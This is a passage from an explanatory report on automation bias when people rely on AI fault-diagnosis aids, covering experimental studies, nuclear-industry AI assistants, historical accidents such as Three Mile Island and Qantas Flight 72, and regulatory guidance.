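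An aid can also help people who are tired. In another Berlin experiment, 32 students worked one session by day and another in the early morning after more than 20 hours awake. With an aid that also carried out the repairs, they identified faults as quickly at night as by day. Surprisingly, they also checked its diagnoses more carefully at night. Only 1 of the 16 students who met a false diagnosis at night followed it, compared with 7 of the 16 who met it by day. The students seem to have made up for their tiredness with extra effort, but they responded more slowly to their other tasks at night. When the researchers took this aid away, the students also diagnosed faults more slowly at night than by day. The experiment tested only one night in a laboratory, and people may not be able to keep up the effort over a long run of night shifts.

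### Misleading predictions in nursing and radiology

More recent studies of AI in medicine show a similar pattern. In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to judge whether patients were heading for an emergency. Each person reviewed ten historical cases with vital signs and laboratory results, and rated their concern from 0 to 10. Depending on the experimental condition, an AI added a predicted chance of an emergency, highlighted relevant data, did both, or did nothing.

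According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), accurate predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%, and the most misleading ones worsened it by more than 100%. The second figure presumably means that misleading predictions left participants, on balance, more concerned about the wrong patients than the right ones, since a share of wrong decisions can't exceed 100%. Morey and colleagues chose cases on which the AI ranged from very good to very poor, so the results show what a misleading prediction can do but not how often one would occur in a hospital.

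The highlighted data did little to protect people from wrong predictions, even when it didn't support them. Rayo says the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, overwhelmed any effect of the highlighting. Morey and colleagues conclude that anyone evaluating AI for safety-critical work should test people and AI together, and include cases where the AI does badly.

Nearly all the participants in that study were students, but experienced professionals also follow wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

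| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped considerably, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The study compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so part of the drop in accuracy came from losing the help of a right suggestion rather than from being misled by a wrong one.

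Some professionals resist AI errors much better. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a crossover trial in which the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Under a strict definition, a pathologist's diagnosis became wrong by adopting the AI's error in only 12 of those 120, or a tenth, although pathologists may have misdiagnosed some of the others even without AI. The radiologists could also see the images, so access to the raw evidence can't explain the difference between the studies. The studies also had very different tasks and AI error rates.

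### Doctors who consult an LLM

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians on the same kind of questions with and without an LLM's answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the LLM's answer.

The physicians' response depended heavily on whether the LLM cited a source that appeared to support its answer. With such a citation, they adopted correct advice 77% of the time, up from 34%, but resisted wrong advice 35% of the time, down from 92%. For every 100 pieces of advice of each kind, a citation was therefore associated with physicians adopting 43 more correct pieces and 57 more wrong ones. This is a net benefit only if the LLM is right in more than 57% of the disagreements in which either it or the physician is right. The LLM probably exceeded that threshold here, since overall accuracy rose.

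The comparison depends on which citations physicians judged to be supportive, so the cited answers may also have been more convincing in other ways. Even so, it is a reason for caution about adding references to make an assistant safer, since a real citation may not support the claim.

Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Half of them could use GPT-4, which is now an old model. The physicians with GPT-4 scored a median of 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), later trials showed more clearly that physicians do better with an LLM, but they still didn't automatically outperform the LLM alone.

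A doctor who reads a written case can add judgement but no new observations, because the case already contains all the evidence the examiners intended. The technician at the pumping station can measure the voltage, which the assistant can't do, so it doesn't follow that plants should take the technician out of the process.

### Explanations and displayed confidence

If people followed wrong advice only because it looked certain, showing the system's real confidence might solve much of the problem. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues recommend that an aid indicate when its confidence is low, but their experiment varied only whether the advice was right, wrong or absent, so it did not test this.

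Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, came closer to testing the idea. Participants diagnosed simulated spacecraft faults with the help of an AI called Daphne. In one session Daphne described the likelihood of each diagnosis in words, and in the other it gave a number with a detailed justification. Participants performed worse when the diagnosis was highly uncertain, but the numbers and justifications helped most in those cases. Because Daphne gave the two together, the experiment can't show whether the numbers alone would have helped. An uncertain diagnosis also differs from a confident error. If Daphne had stated 95% confidence in the wrong fault, a more precise display might only have made the error more persuasive.

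In their earlier experiment, *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025) assigned 30 people to an AI of high, medium or low accuracy, and each person used it with and without explanations. Explanations improved performance and raised trust. Accuracy also affected performance but had no significant effect on trust. People's trust may therefore have depended more on whether the AI gave explanations than on whether it was right. With about ten people at each level of accuracy, though, the experiment could have missed a real effect of accuracy on trust.

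The form of an explanation also matters. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students examined medical images with AI advice. Explanations in words led them to rely on the AI too much, while words combined with highlighting on the image were the most useful. This is relevant to LLMs, which explain nearly everything in words. *Augmentation or erosion?* says fluent, assured language plausibly worsens automation bias, but found no study testing this directly. There is also little evidence on whether hedged wording, such as "this may be a winding fault", would make a technician more likely to check the diagnosis.

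*Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) applies these ideas to a proposed screen that gives operators several candidate faults, with confidence levels, reasons, trends and a check for faulty sensors. However, the leading diagnosis appears in a yellow panel, and operators have to select it to see the alternatives and their confidence levels. The results with the red bar in the nursing study suggest that many people might not look further. Cho and Lee present only a design, so they have no results showing whether operators would.

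### Arrangements that might help

Having people make their own diagnosis before seeing the aid's seems sensible, because nearly all the students without an aid diagnosed the critical fault correctly. If the others had written down a diagnosis first, most would have noticed that the aid's was different. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, which found steep drops in face-matching performance when AI predictions were wrong, cites preliminary evidence that deciding first reduces over-reliance. The medical evidence doesn't clearly favour either order. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Deciding first also loses some of the time an aid saves, so it makes most sense for decisions that could hurt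 someone.

There is better evidence that experiencing a false diagnosis helps. In the 88-student experiment, one false diagnosis at the start of the session reduced the share of students who followed a later false diagnosis from 20% to 5%. Students who had seen the early failure then opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the others. Their trust gradually recovered as the aid gave correct diagnoses again, but they kept checking. The true effect could be much smaller or larger, because only 11 students followed the later false diagnosis, and the session lasted two hours at most.

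This seems to conflict with *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review which concluded that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. But the Berlin experiment found only a reduction, and two students who had already seen a false diagnosis still followed a later one. Every student in these experiments had received a warning, so instructions alone clearly weren't enough. A plant could include convincing false diagnoses in simulator exercises, where nobody is near a live conductor. Bahner and colleagues' results suggest that the exercises should also include false claims that equipment is safe, because practice at spotting false diagnoses might not help people spot those claims.

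A long run of correct diagnoses doesn't necessarily make people more likely to accept a wrong one. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) warns that people can accept an LLM's remaining errors more easily when it is more accurate. In the 88-student experiment, however, 6 of the 22 students with no earlier failure followed the false diagnosis after five correct ones, and only 3 of 22 did so after 20. The difference may be chance, and months of reliable service could have an effect that two hours did not.

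### A person as a safety layer

The Berlin figures allow a rough test of suppliers' common claim that AI advice is safe because a human makes the final decision. Suppose an assistant gives a false diagnosis in 100 of every 10,000 cases. If the reviewer made mistakes independently of the assistant, at the rate of the unaided students (1 in 14), about 7 of those 100 would get through. At the rate of the students who saw the aid's false diagnosis (18 in 42), about 43 would. The reviewer would still stop more than half of the errors, but would let through about six times as many as if their mistakes were independent. The 1 in 14 rate is based on a single student's mistake, so the factor of six is only an illustration.

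A voltage test is a much stronger safeguard, but it also depends on attention. Some of the Berlin students looked at a low nitrogen flow and remembered it as normal. A fixed procedure that covers every conductor leaves less to the technician's judgement.

A person can also fail as a safety layer by ignoring or misusing advice. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, describe an experiment with 92 people, mostly master's students, in the simulated control room of a formaldehyde plant. After an hour of training, they handled three emergencies. One group had an AI system that suggested procedures, and could also read the same kind of procedures on a screen.

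Many in this group preferred the ordinary procedures. Some turned to the AI only when they had too little time to work through the procedures properly, which also left them the least time to check its advice. Others tried to follow both, thought they conflicted, and gave up on the AI. Several didn't immediately notice its suggestions, and some skipped crucial steps while using it. People didn't reliably follow human advice either. In the hardest scenario, a supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm alone, and none of them did. These observations don't include counts or a comparison between groups, so they show what can go wrong but not how often. They suggest that a supplier can't assume an operator in an emergency will calmly compare an AI's advice with the evidence.

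### From students to experienced technicians

The Berlin students had technical backgrounds and could diagnose the simulated faults well, so they were reasonable stand-ins for newly trained operators. But they had used the system for only a few hours, and a mistake could not injure them. Fear of injury might make a technician more careful than a student, while months of good advice from the system and pressure to restart a pump might make a technician less careful. Manzey and colleagues say it is difficult to judge how the short timescale affected their results.

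The radiologists' results suggest that experience reduces automation bias without removing it. Manzey and colleagues also describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder with pilots in simulated icing. Correct advice improved the pilots' decisions, but wrong advice made their decisions worse than they were with no aid, even though the pilots could feel the aircraft behaving in a way that contradicted the advice.

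Evidence from nuclear operators is disputed. Researchers have proposed a "lumberjack effect", in which the more of a task automation takes over, the more it should help when it works and hurt when it fails. A review of 18 studies supported this, but little of the data came from professionals in realistic settings. Jamieson and Skraaning then tested computerised procedures with professional crews in a simulated nuclear plant and found no such trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that a plant valve had failed in that experiment, but the computerised procedures had kept working. The crews never received wrong advice, so their good performance doesn't show that they would have caught it. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues accept that it remains an open question whether the effect occurs in real work settings.

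Research in everyday work is scarce. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of LLM diagnostic support use fixed written cases or structured tasks. One exception is *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients that checked whether doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments. Software did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the test could easily miss a few wrong assessments that doctors accepted.

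The Berlin experiments were easier than the pumping station job in one respect. With a few clicks, participants could reach readings that plainly contradicted the false diagnosis. At the station, the breaker flag and the drawing are consistent with the claim that the box is dead, so even a careful check against them wouldn't expose the mistake.

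## Systems in use and accident reports

An AI search tool could have found the pumping station's outdated drawing in seconds and cited it correctly. US nuclear plants have begun to use AI assistants for this kind of work. The suppliers publish how many plants use them and how many hours they might save, but very little about how often their diagnoses proved right. Accident investigations are a better record of what happens when workers act on an indication that looks certain but is wrong, although the machines involved were much simpler than an LLM.

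### An assistant for the US nuclear fleet

In August 2026, the California start-up Atomic Canyon opened its Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, or NIVA, to commercial nuclear plants across the United States. According to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool*, EPRI, the Nuclear Energy Institute (a trade association) and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations chose the company through a competitive process and helped it develop and validate the tool. Plant operators set up the last of these bodies after the Three Mile Island accident to review one another's safety.

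NIVA launched with two assistants, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*. The Knowledge Assistant answers plain-language questions using regulatory guides, industry standards and EPRI's technical reports. The Operating Experience Assistant searches records of past events at nuclear plants and lets users ask follow-up questions about the results.

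Both use FERMI, a set of retrieval models that Atomic Canyon trained on about 53 million pages of public documents from the US nuclear regulator. These models turn each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software also embeds the user's question and finds the closest passages, and an LLM writes an answer from them. Nuclear Engineering International reports that every answer has inline citations, which staff can open and check.

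Embedding search finds relevant documents even when they use different words from the question. It is less suited to choosing between two revisions of the same manual, because their embeddings would be nearly identical. The software therefore needs a separate record of which revision applies to which machine.

Staff at several companies tried the assistants for six months before the launch. One of the companies was Constellation Energy, which runs 21 reactors at 12 plants. The launch reports don't give the number of pilot answers that were checked or the share that were wrong. *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (2026), a presentation to the US regulator by EPRI's Robert Austin, warned that all its screenshots showed "UNVERIFIED OUTPUT". The same warning could be useful on a technician's screen.

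### The planned troubleshooting function

NIVA does not yet offer fault diagnosis to the whole fleet. In March 2026, Austin's schedule listed a troubleshooting module for April to June. At the August launch, Atomic Canyon was still developing it and hoped to start a pilot before the end of the year.

Nuclear Engineering International says the module will guide plant operators step by step through mechanical and system problems and suggest where equipment may have failed. Each suggestion will have a citation so that engineers can check it against the original plant records "before taking physical action". This check would expose an invented torque setting, but it would not reveal the pumping station's second supply, which is not on the original drawing.

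EPRI already has a separate troubleshooting chatbot, TroubleBot, which its members can use in a test version. According to Czeszumska (2026), in *AI in Action*, the user describes the problem and can upload drawings, manuals and design documents. TroubleBot combines these with EPRI's reports and general information about plant designs, then produces a "support/refute table" with the document, page number and text behind each entry.

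Such a table makes it harder to present only the evidence that fits the diagnosis. For the tripped pump, a row on the failed winding might list the overcurrent flag as support and a normal insulation reading as evidence against. A buyer could test TroubleBot as De Silva and colleagues tested other models, by reversing a decisive reading and seeing whether the entry moves to the other column. If it doesn't, the table doesn't reflect the readings. Czeszumska gives no error rate for TroubleBot.

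### Neutron at Diablo Canyon

NIVA grew out of Neutron Enterprise, a document-search tool at Diablo Canyon, California's last working nuclear plant. The plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), announced the project in November 2024 as the first on-site use of generative AI at a US nuclear plant. According to The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* (2025), the software runs on processors at the plant with no cloud connection. In April 2025 staff could search only public regulatory documents, and PG&E planned to add the plant's own procedures and reports later that year. Maureen Zawalick, a PG&E vice president, called the tool a "copilot", not a "decision-maker".

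Trey Lauderdale, Atomic Canyon's chief executive, argued that Neutron carries little risk because workers can return to their old search methods if it fails to find something. That works when a search returns nothing, but a worker who receives a plausible page from the wrong manual has no obvious reason to search again. The Markup also points out that Neutron's summaries may contain errors, although the documents themselves stay unchanged, so workers need to open the documents to catch those errors.

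The Diablo Canyon Independent Safety Committee, a state-appointed body, learned of the plant's AI project from news reports. After two fact-finding visits, it called the plant's use of AI "positive" and had no safety concerns. The committee reviewed a document-search tool, so its view doesn't extend to an assistant that diagnoses equipment.

Nuclear Engineering International goes further and says field-testing at Diablo Canyon proved the AI could handle nuclear jargon without dangerous errors or hallucinations. It gives no data to support this, not even the number of answers checked.

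### Nuclearn's experience with a harder task

Nuclearn, a company in Phoenix, sells AI for corrective action programs, which every US nuclear plant must have to record, assess and resolve problems. Workers file a "condition report" for each problem, and staff screen the reports to decide what each one needs. According to Latitude Media's *How Nuclearn is using AI to streamline nuclear development*, the company has to train this product for each customer because the programs differ and general methods aren't accurate enough. Accuracy measured at one plant may therefore not hold at another.

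In *Automating 50.59s with AI (and some other Engineering tasks too)*, a presentation on the regulator's website, the company's chief executive, Fox, discusses the rule on when a plant may change its equipment or procedures without asking the regulator first. Staff decide whether the rule applies, then screen the change with a short list of questions, and carry out a full evaluation only if necessary. Fox asked Claude Opus 4.1, then a leading model, to do a screening. It listed four questions where the industry's guidance has two, and mixed in criteria from another stage. The answer looked professional, and only a reader who knew the guidance would have noticed the mistakes.

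This is one example, using a model that has since been replaced, from a company that profits if general-purpose models fall short. But Fox also questions Nuclearn's own approach. It breaks the first stage alone into more than 20 steps and over 80 separate LLM calls, some of which check or challenge earlier ones. The checking matters because if all 80 calls had to be right, and each had an independent 99% chance, the chain would succeed only 45% of the time (0.99⁸⁰). Fox considers the first two stages ready for use. He answers "Maybe" on whether the full evaluations are rigorous enough, but he is sure that they speed up an engineer's research.

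### What the published figures measure

Suppliers provide most of the public numbers, often through the trade press. The accuracy claim for FERMI appears in Utility Dive, and the estimate of time saved is on Nuclearn's web page *Backlogs are risk*. The one reported success at diagnosing equipment comes from GPS Daily's *Nuclearn Deploys Gamma2 AI to Revolutionize Nuclear Plant Operations* (2025). The adoption figures come from an October article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, which Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes at length.

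| Figure | Who reports it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all 94 US reactors offered AI in 2026, and most accepted | IEEE Spectrum | Adoption |
| More than 65 reactors worldwide | Nuclearn | Adoption |
| 15,000 hours a year | PG&E | Time staff spent searching records before the full rollout |
| 40 reports a day, 15 minutes each, half of them automated | Nuclearn | Assumptions behind an estimate of time saved |
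| "40% more accurate" than existing solutions | Atomic Canyon | Results from FERMI |
| 80% of test questions right or partly right | EPRI | A prototype that answers questions about dismantling nuclear plants |
| One pump problem solved in under four hours | Nuclearn | A single diagnosis |

Nuclearn's adoption figures are a little uncertain. IEEE Spectrum reports "more than 65 U.S. partners", whereas Fox and Latitude Media both report 65 reactors worldwide.

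PG&E's 15,000 hours is an estimate of the time the whole task takes, not the time the tool would save. Zawalick expected the tool to cut it sharply. Nuclearn's assumptions imply a saving of five hours a day, or about 1,800 hours a year, if nobody spends time checking the results. At that rate the software would screen 7,300 reports a year. If it misjudged 1 in 100, 73 problems a year would get the wrong priority, but the time saved would be the same.

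The claim that FERMI is "40% more accurate" than older tools is hard to interpret without a baseline. If it means a relative improvement, the older tools were right at most 71% of the time, since 1.4 times anything higher would exceed 100%. If it means 40 percentage points, they were right at most 60% of the time. FERMI finds documents, so the claim isn't about diagnosis. EPRI's 80% includes partly correct answers, and an isolation procedure that names only one of two supplies is partly correct.

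Only the last row is about finding a fault in a machine. Nuclearn's Gamma2 model reportedly drew on 20 years of records to resolve a long-standing problem with an auxiliary feedwater pump at a Texas plant. An LLM should be good at this kind of work, since few engineers have time to read 20 years of records. But GPS Daily reports one success without the number of attempts, so we can't use it to estimate how often Gamma2 is right.

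In Nuclear Engineering International's *Working smarter in nuclear*, one of the founders says users feel "more confident that I haven't missed something", and takes this as a sign that the AI is doing its job. That may be right, but someone would feel the same way just before an omission error, when the tool has missed the same thing they have.

ScottMadden, a consultancy, describes AI activity in the nuclear industry as widespread but its measurable operating value as "still emerging". Outside the nuclear industry, a trial of IBM's Condition Insight Agent at 14 sites produced an error figure for unsupported statements but not for wrong diagnoses. EPRI says its next tests will put assistants into utilities' daily work and measure accuracy, trust and operational impact, which would begin to provide the missing evidence.

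IEEE Spectrum notes that NIVA and Nuclearn's models "report to humans" and stay well away from plant operations, which rules out an LLM opening a valve by itself. The assistant at the pumping station also reports to a human, and the danger is that the human will believe it when it is wrong. Accident investigators have studied this problem for decades.

### A light at Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it, as designed. About ten seconds later, the control system cut the power that held the valve open. A light in the control room went out, and the operators concluded that the valve had closed. But the light showed only whether the valve had power, and the valve had stuck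 open.

Cooling water escaped through the valve for two hours and 22 minutes. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found plenty of evidence that could have alerted the operators to the open valve. The pipe downstream of the valve reached 285°F (about 140°C), and a plant procedure listed 200°F as a sign that the valve was open. But a valve had been leaking slightly before the accident, so the operators were used to high readings there. Pressure was also rising in the tank that collected the escaping water, but its gauge was on a panel behind the main console.

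The level reading from the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor, also misled the operators. They used it to judge how much water was in the system, but it rose even as the reactor lost water. They had learned to avoid overfilling the system, so they cut back the emergency cooling that had started automatically, and about half of the reactor core melted.

The operators explained each odd reading separately, although a valve stuck open would have explained both the hot pipe and the filling tank. They had ruled out that fault because the light indicated that the valve was closed. A diagnostic program that treated "valve closed" as a measurement would also have ruled it out, however sound the rest of its reasoning.

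Afterwards, the US regulator required plant control rooms to show the actual position of such valves. The industry also rewrote its emergency procedures around symptoms such as falling pressure or rising temperature, so that operators could keep the core cool before they knew what had failed. Proving a terminal box dead similarly protects the technician whatever caused the trip.

### Valid data on Qantas Flight 72

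On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth twice pitched nose-down without any command from the pilots. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew members were injured. Many of the injured had been out of their seats or not wearing seat belts.

The aircraft had three units that each supplied air data, such as altitude and speed, to its flight control computers. The investigators concluded that one of them had begun to send some altitude values labelled as angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. This produced brief spikes of about 50 degrees when the true angle was about 2, and the unit marked these figures as valid.

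The other two units gave normal readings throughout, and the flight control computers compared all three. When one value differed too much from the others, the computers ignored it and used an earlier value for 1.2 seconds. But if a second spike arrived just as that period ended, the computers accepted it. They then reacted as if the aircraft were close to stalling and pushed the nose down.

The pilots had better reason for doubt than the software did, because they were getting stall and overspeed warnings, which made little sense together. But the computers acted directly on the controls before the pilots could weigh the evidence. This is the strongest argument for keeping AI diagnosis advisory, at least for now.

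Airbus changed how the computers process angle of attack, and gave crews a procedure for switching off a unit that behaves like this. The investigators never established what triggered the fault. They knew of only three occurrences in more than 128 million hours of operation, so testing before the unit entered service had almost no chance of finding it.

AI designed to correct sensor readings can create a similar labelling problem. The U.S. Department of Energy's *New AI Tools Could Save Constellation Reactor Fleet Millions* describes software from the company Blue Wave that uses historical data to improve sensor measurements inside reactor cores. Sensors drift, and better estimates could prevent needless shutdowns. But a corrected value is a calculation, and if a diagnostic assistant receives it labelled "measured", the assistant will treat it as a direct reading and its user won't know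 to question it.

### Friendly aircraft classified as missiles

During the Iraq war in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado in March and an American F/A-18 in April, killing three aircrew in total. The Patriot's software tracks objects in the air and classifies them by how they fly. It classified the Tornado, which was returning to its base in Kuwait, as a missile that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew believed they were under attack and fired.

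Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the crew had about a minute to decide, and that their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. They had little contrary evidence, because the equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had probably failed and the battery lacked the communications for a wider picture of the airspace. Waiting might have helped, because the software would probably have changed its classification as the aircraft's path changed.

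In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) cite the two incidents as cases of automation bias, writing that the operators followed the system's classification even though they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong. But they also say that an error isn't automation bias if the person had no contradictory evidence, or no reasonable chance to check. By that standard, the crew's mistake in the Tornado incident is a doubtful example. Another source of information would probably have helped them more than better training in scepticism.

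A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, reached a similar conclusion in 2005. It recommended better identification of friendly aircraft, better data sharing, and more operator control over a system that had run largely automatically. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, which produced millions of possible encounters with Patriot batteries. With that many encounters, even a very rare misclassification was likely to happen at least once.

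### What carries over to an LLM

None of these systems was an LLM, so their failure rates can't be used to estimate how often an LLM will be wrong. They also didn't produce fluent explanations. Such explanations might make an error more persuasive, or might give an alert user something to check.

The mistake at Three Mile Island applies most directly to AI fault diagnosis. The light correctly showed that the valve had no power, and the operators inferred that it was closed. The pumping-station assistant went from "tripped" to "dead" in the same way, but within a single sentence, where a technician may not notice that a step is missing.

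An LLM with the valve's wiring diagram in its records could also have helped. An operator could have asked it what the light actually showed and had the answer in seconds. That is a good use for a tool like NIVA, because the answer is in a document and the operator can check the citation. The operator would still have needed the thermometer on the pipe to tell whether the valve was closed at that moment.

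Flight 72 is a reason to treat a validity flag as a claim that needs checking. The same unit produced both the flag and the bad data, much as an LLM produces both an answer and its stated confidence in that answer. Readings from the other two units revealed the fault.

### Why a lack of reports proves little

The published accounts of NIVA, Neutron and Nuclearn's tools describe no injury or unsafe job that resulted from their advice. This is weak evidence that the advice is safe, because such a case becomes public only if someone realises that the advice was wrong, connects it to what happened and reports it, and an employer or investigator then publishes it.

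Suppose an assistant gives unsafe advice with probability p, and each case has a chance r of reaching the public. After n consultations without a public report, the zero-failure rule gives a 95% upper bound of

p ≤ 3 ÷ (n × r)

With a million consultations and perfect reporting, the bound is 3 in a million. If only 1 case in 100 becomes public, the bound rises to 3 in 10,000, which is 30 times the error rate that the terminal-box example could tolerate without a voltage test. Nobody knows the reporting fraction r for AI advice, and it may be very small.

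Ordinary accident records could easily omit the AI's role. OSHA's Form 301, which US employers use to record an injury, has fields for what the employee was doing, what happened and which object or substance caused the harm. It has no field for whose advice the employee was following. If a technician asked a chatbot on a personal phone, the employer may not know about it.

Near misses would be more informative, because there should be many more of them. But suppose the assistant reports that the box is dead, and the technician tests it anyway and finds mains voltage. Nobody is hurt, and the technician isolates the heater and continues the job. The assistant's supplier never hears about the error and records the technician as a satisfied user.

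Nuclear plants are better placed than most to catch such cases, because their corrective action programs already collect reports of problems as minor as cracked pavement. A plant could file a condition report for every wrong AI answer that mattered. An investigator would need the report to include the question, the answer, the model version, the documents it retrieved and what the technician found. These details would have to be recorded promptly because an LLM may give a different answer the next day, whereas the wiring of the light at Three Mile Island could still be examined after the accident.

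A report also has to reach the people who need it. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor had the same manufacturer as Three Mile Island's. The operators saw the pressuriser level rise and cut back the emergency cooling, as the operators at Three Mile Island later did. They found the open valve after about 20 minutes, and because the reactor was at only 9% power, the core was undamaged. Engineers at the manufacturer wanted to send other plants clearer instructions, but the operators at Three Mile Island had not received them when the accident happened there 18 months later.

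## What regulators, standards and expert panels conclude

Official guidance could pass on a warning like the one from Davis-Besse before the next accident. AI advice has no comparable accident record, so agencies and panels have relied mainly on expert judgement. How much weight a plant should give each document depends on what its experts examined.

### A warning from nine agencies

In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart ASD's ACSC and seven partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. The guidance is voluntary and mostly about security, but it states that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology environments.

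The sentence comes from one entry in a table of risks. In the same entry, the agencies say only that AI in general "may not be reliable enough" to make critical decisions independently, because it can fabricate a plausible answer and so give operators false information. They cite no test of how often this happens, so the sentence is their judgement rather than a test result. Some later tests support that judgement. In DiagnosticIQ, for example, the leading model usually kept its old answer after the readings no longer supported it.

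It is less clear what counts as making a safety decision, because CISA and ASD's ACSC also expect AI to support operators' decisions. A broad reading, which would not let the assistant at the pumping station call the terminal box dead, fits the agencies' reasoning better, because false information is just as dangerous when it is given as advice. A narrow reading would allow the statement because the technician decides whether to open the box.

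The guidance sorts plant systems into layers using the Purdue model, a common way to separate control equipment from office networks. This report adds the pumping-station examples for illustration.

| Level | What it contains | At the pumping station | Typical AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Current transformer, breaker mechanism | None, but supplies data |
| 1 | Local controllers | Pump controller | Small predictive models |
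| 2 | Supervision of one process | Alarm screen | Models that detect anomalies |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Store of past readings | Models that predict maintenance needs |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Manuals, drawings, AI assistant | LLMs and AI agents |

This describes common practice and doesn't forbid an LLM at the lower levels, but the agencies recommend sending data out of the control network without giving the AI a permanent way back in. That helps stop an LLM from closing a breaker, but a technician can still read its advice at level 4 and act on it by hand at level 0.

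For this reason, the advice on checking matters more here than the network design. CISA and ASD's ACSC want staff trained to validate AI output against other sources, such as vibration sensors, temperature sensors, voltage readings and human senses. Human senses work well for a noisy bearing, but a terminal looks the same live or dead, so it has to be checked with a voltage reading.

### False alarms and fallbacks

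The agencies also tell operators to compare an AI system's false positives with the base rate of true ones. Suppose a monitoring tool checks 10,000 motors, 50 of which have a developing fault. The tool catches 90% of the faults and wrongly flags 2% of the healthy motors. It raises 45 true alarms and 199 false ones, so only 18% of its alarms are real, although its supplier could truthfully advertise 98% accuracy. Operators may then start ignoring the alarms, including the real ones.

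The guidance includes a fictional assessment of an AI tool that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The assessment lists only one risk, that staff might replace equipment too early, and omits the risk that the tool might miss a failure. It measures success by downtime, maintenance cost and equipment effectiveness. A plant that copied this template could approve a diagnostic tool without checking how often it misses dangerous faults.

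If an AI system's performance drops below a set threshold, the agencies expect the plant to return to conventional automation or manual work. Staff therefore need to keep their manual skills, and safety procedures need to cover ways to bypass the AI. When the AI's role is to give advice, the drop is hard to notice because a confident error raises no alarm, so the plant has to compare diagnoses with what technicians find. CISA and ASD's ACSC also want vendors to tell customers if they discover that a product can give improper advice. This would be a valuable contract term because near misses with AI advice otherwise tend to go unreported.

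### The Nuclear Energy Agency's exercise

The Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body within the OECD, had regulators, plant operators and technologists work through a hypothetical safety case for an AI that monitors live reactor data for anomalies. About 30 people attended the main workshop, in Toronto in October 2025, according to OECD NEA's *AI in nuclear operations*.

Participants in the OECD NEA's RegLab project concluded that an explanation from the AI is not enough where an error could have serious consequences. The NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* calls for "defence in depth", meaning several layers of protection that would all have to fail before anyone came to harm. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) gives examples. A plant could check the AI's output against fixed rules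 or a physics model, or use the AI only as a second analysis alongside its conventional methods. Participants also suggested tight boundaries to keep an AI from working outside the conditions it was trained on.

Argonne's PRO-AID already works in a similar way, using equations to make the diagnosis. But a physics model of the pump would have no equation for the rewired heater.

The exercise tested a safety argument rather than an AI's performance, and it produced no error rates. The AI's task, spotting anomalies in sensor data, is also narrower than answering a technician's questions. The exercise is still useful because experienced regulators from several countries tried to build a safety case and found that the AI's explanations couldn't support it alone.

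### Where nuclear regulators stand

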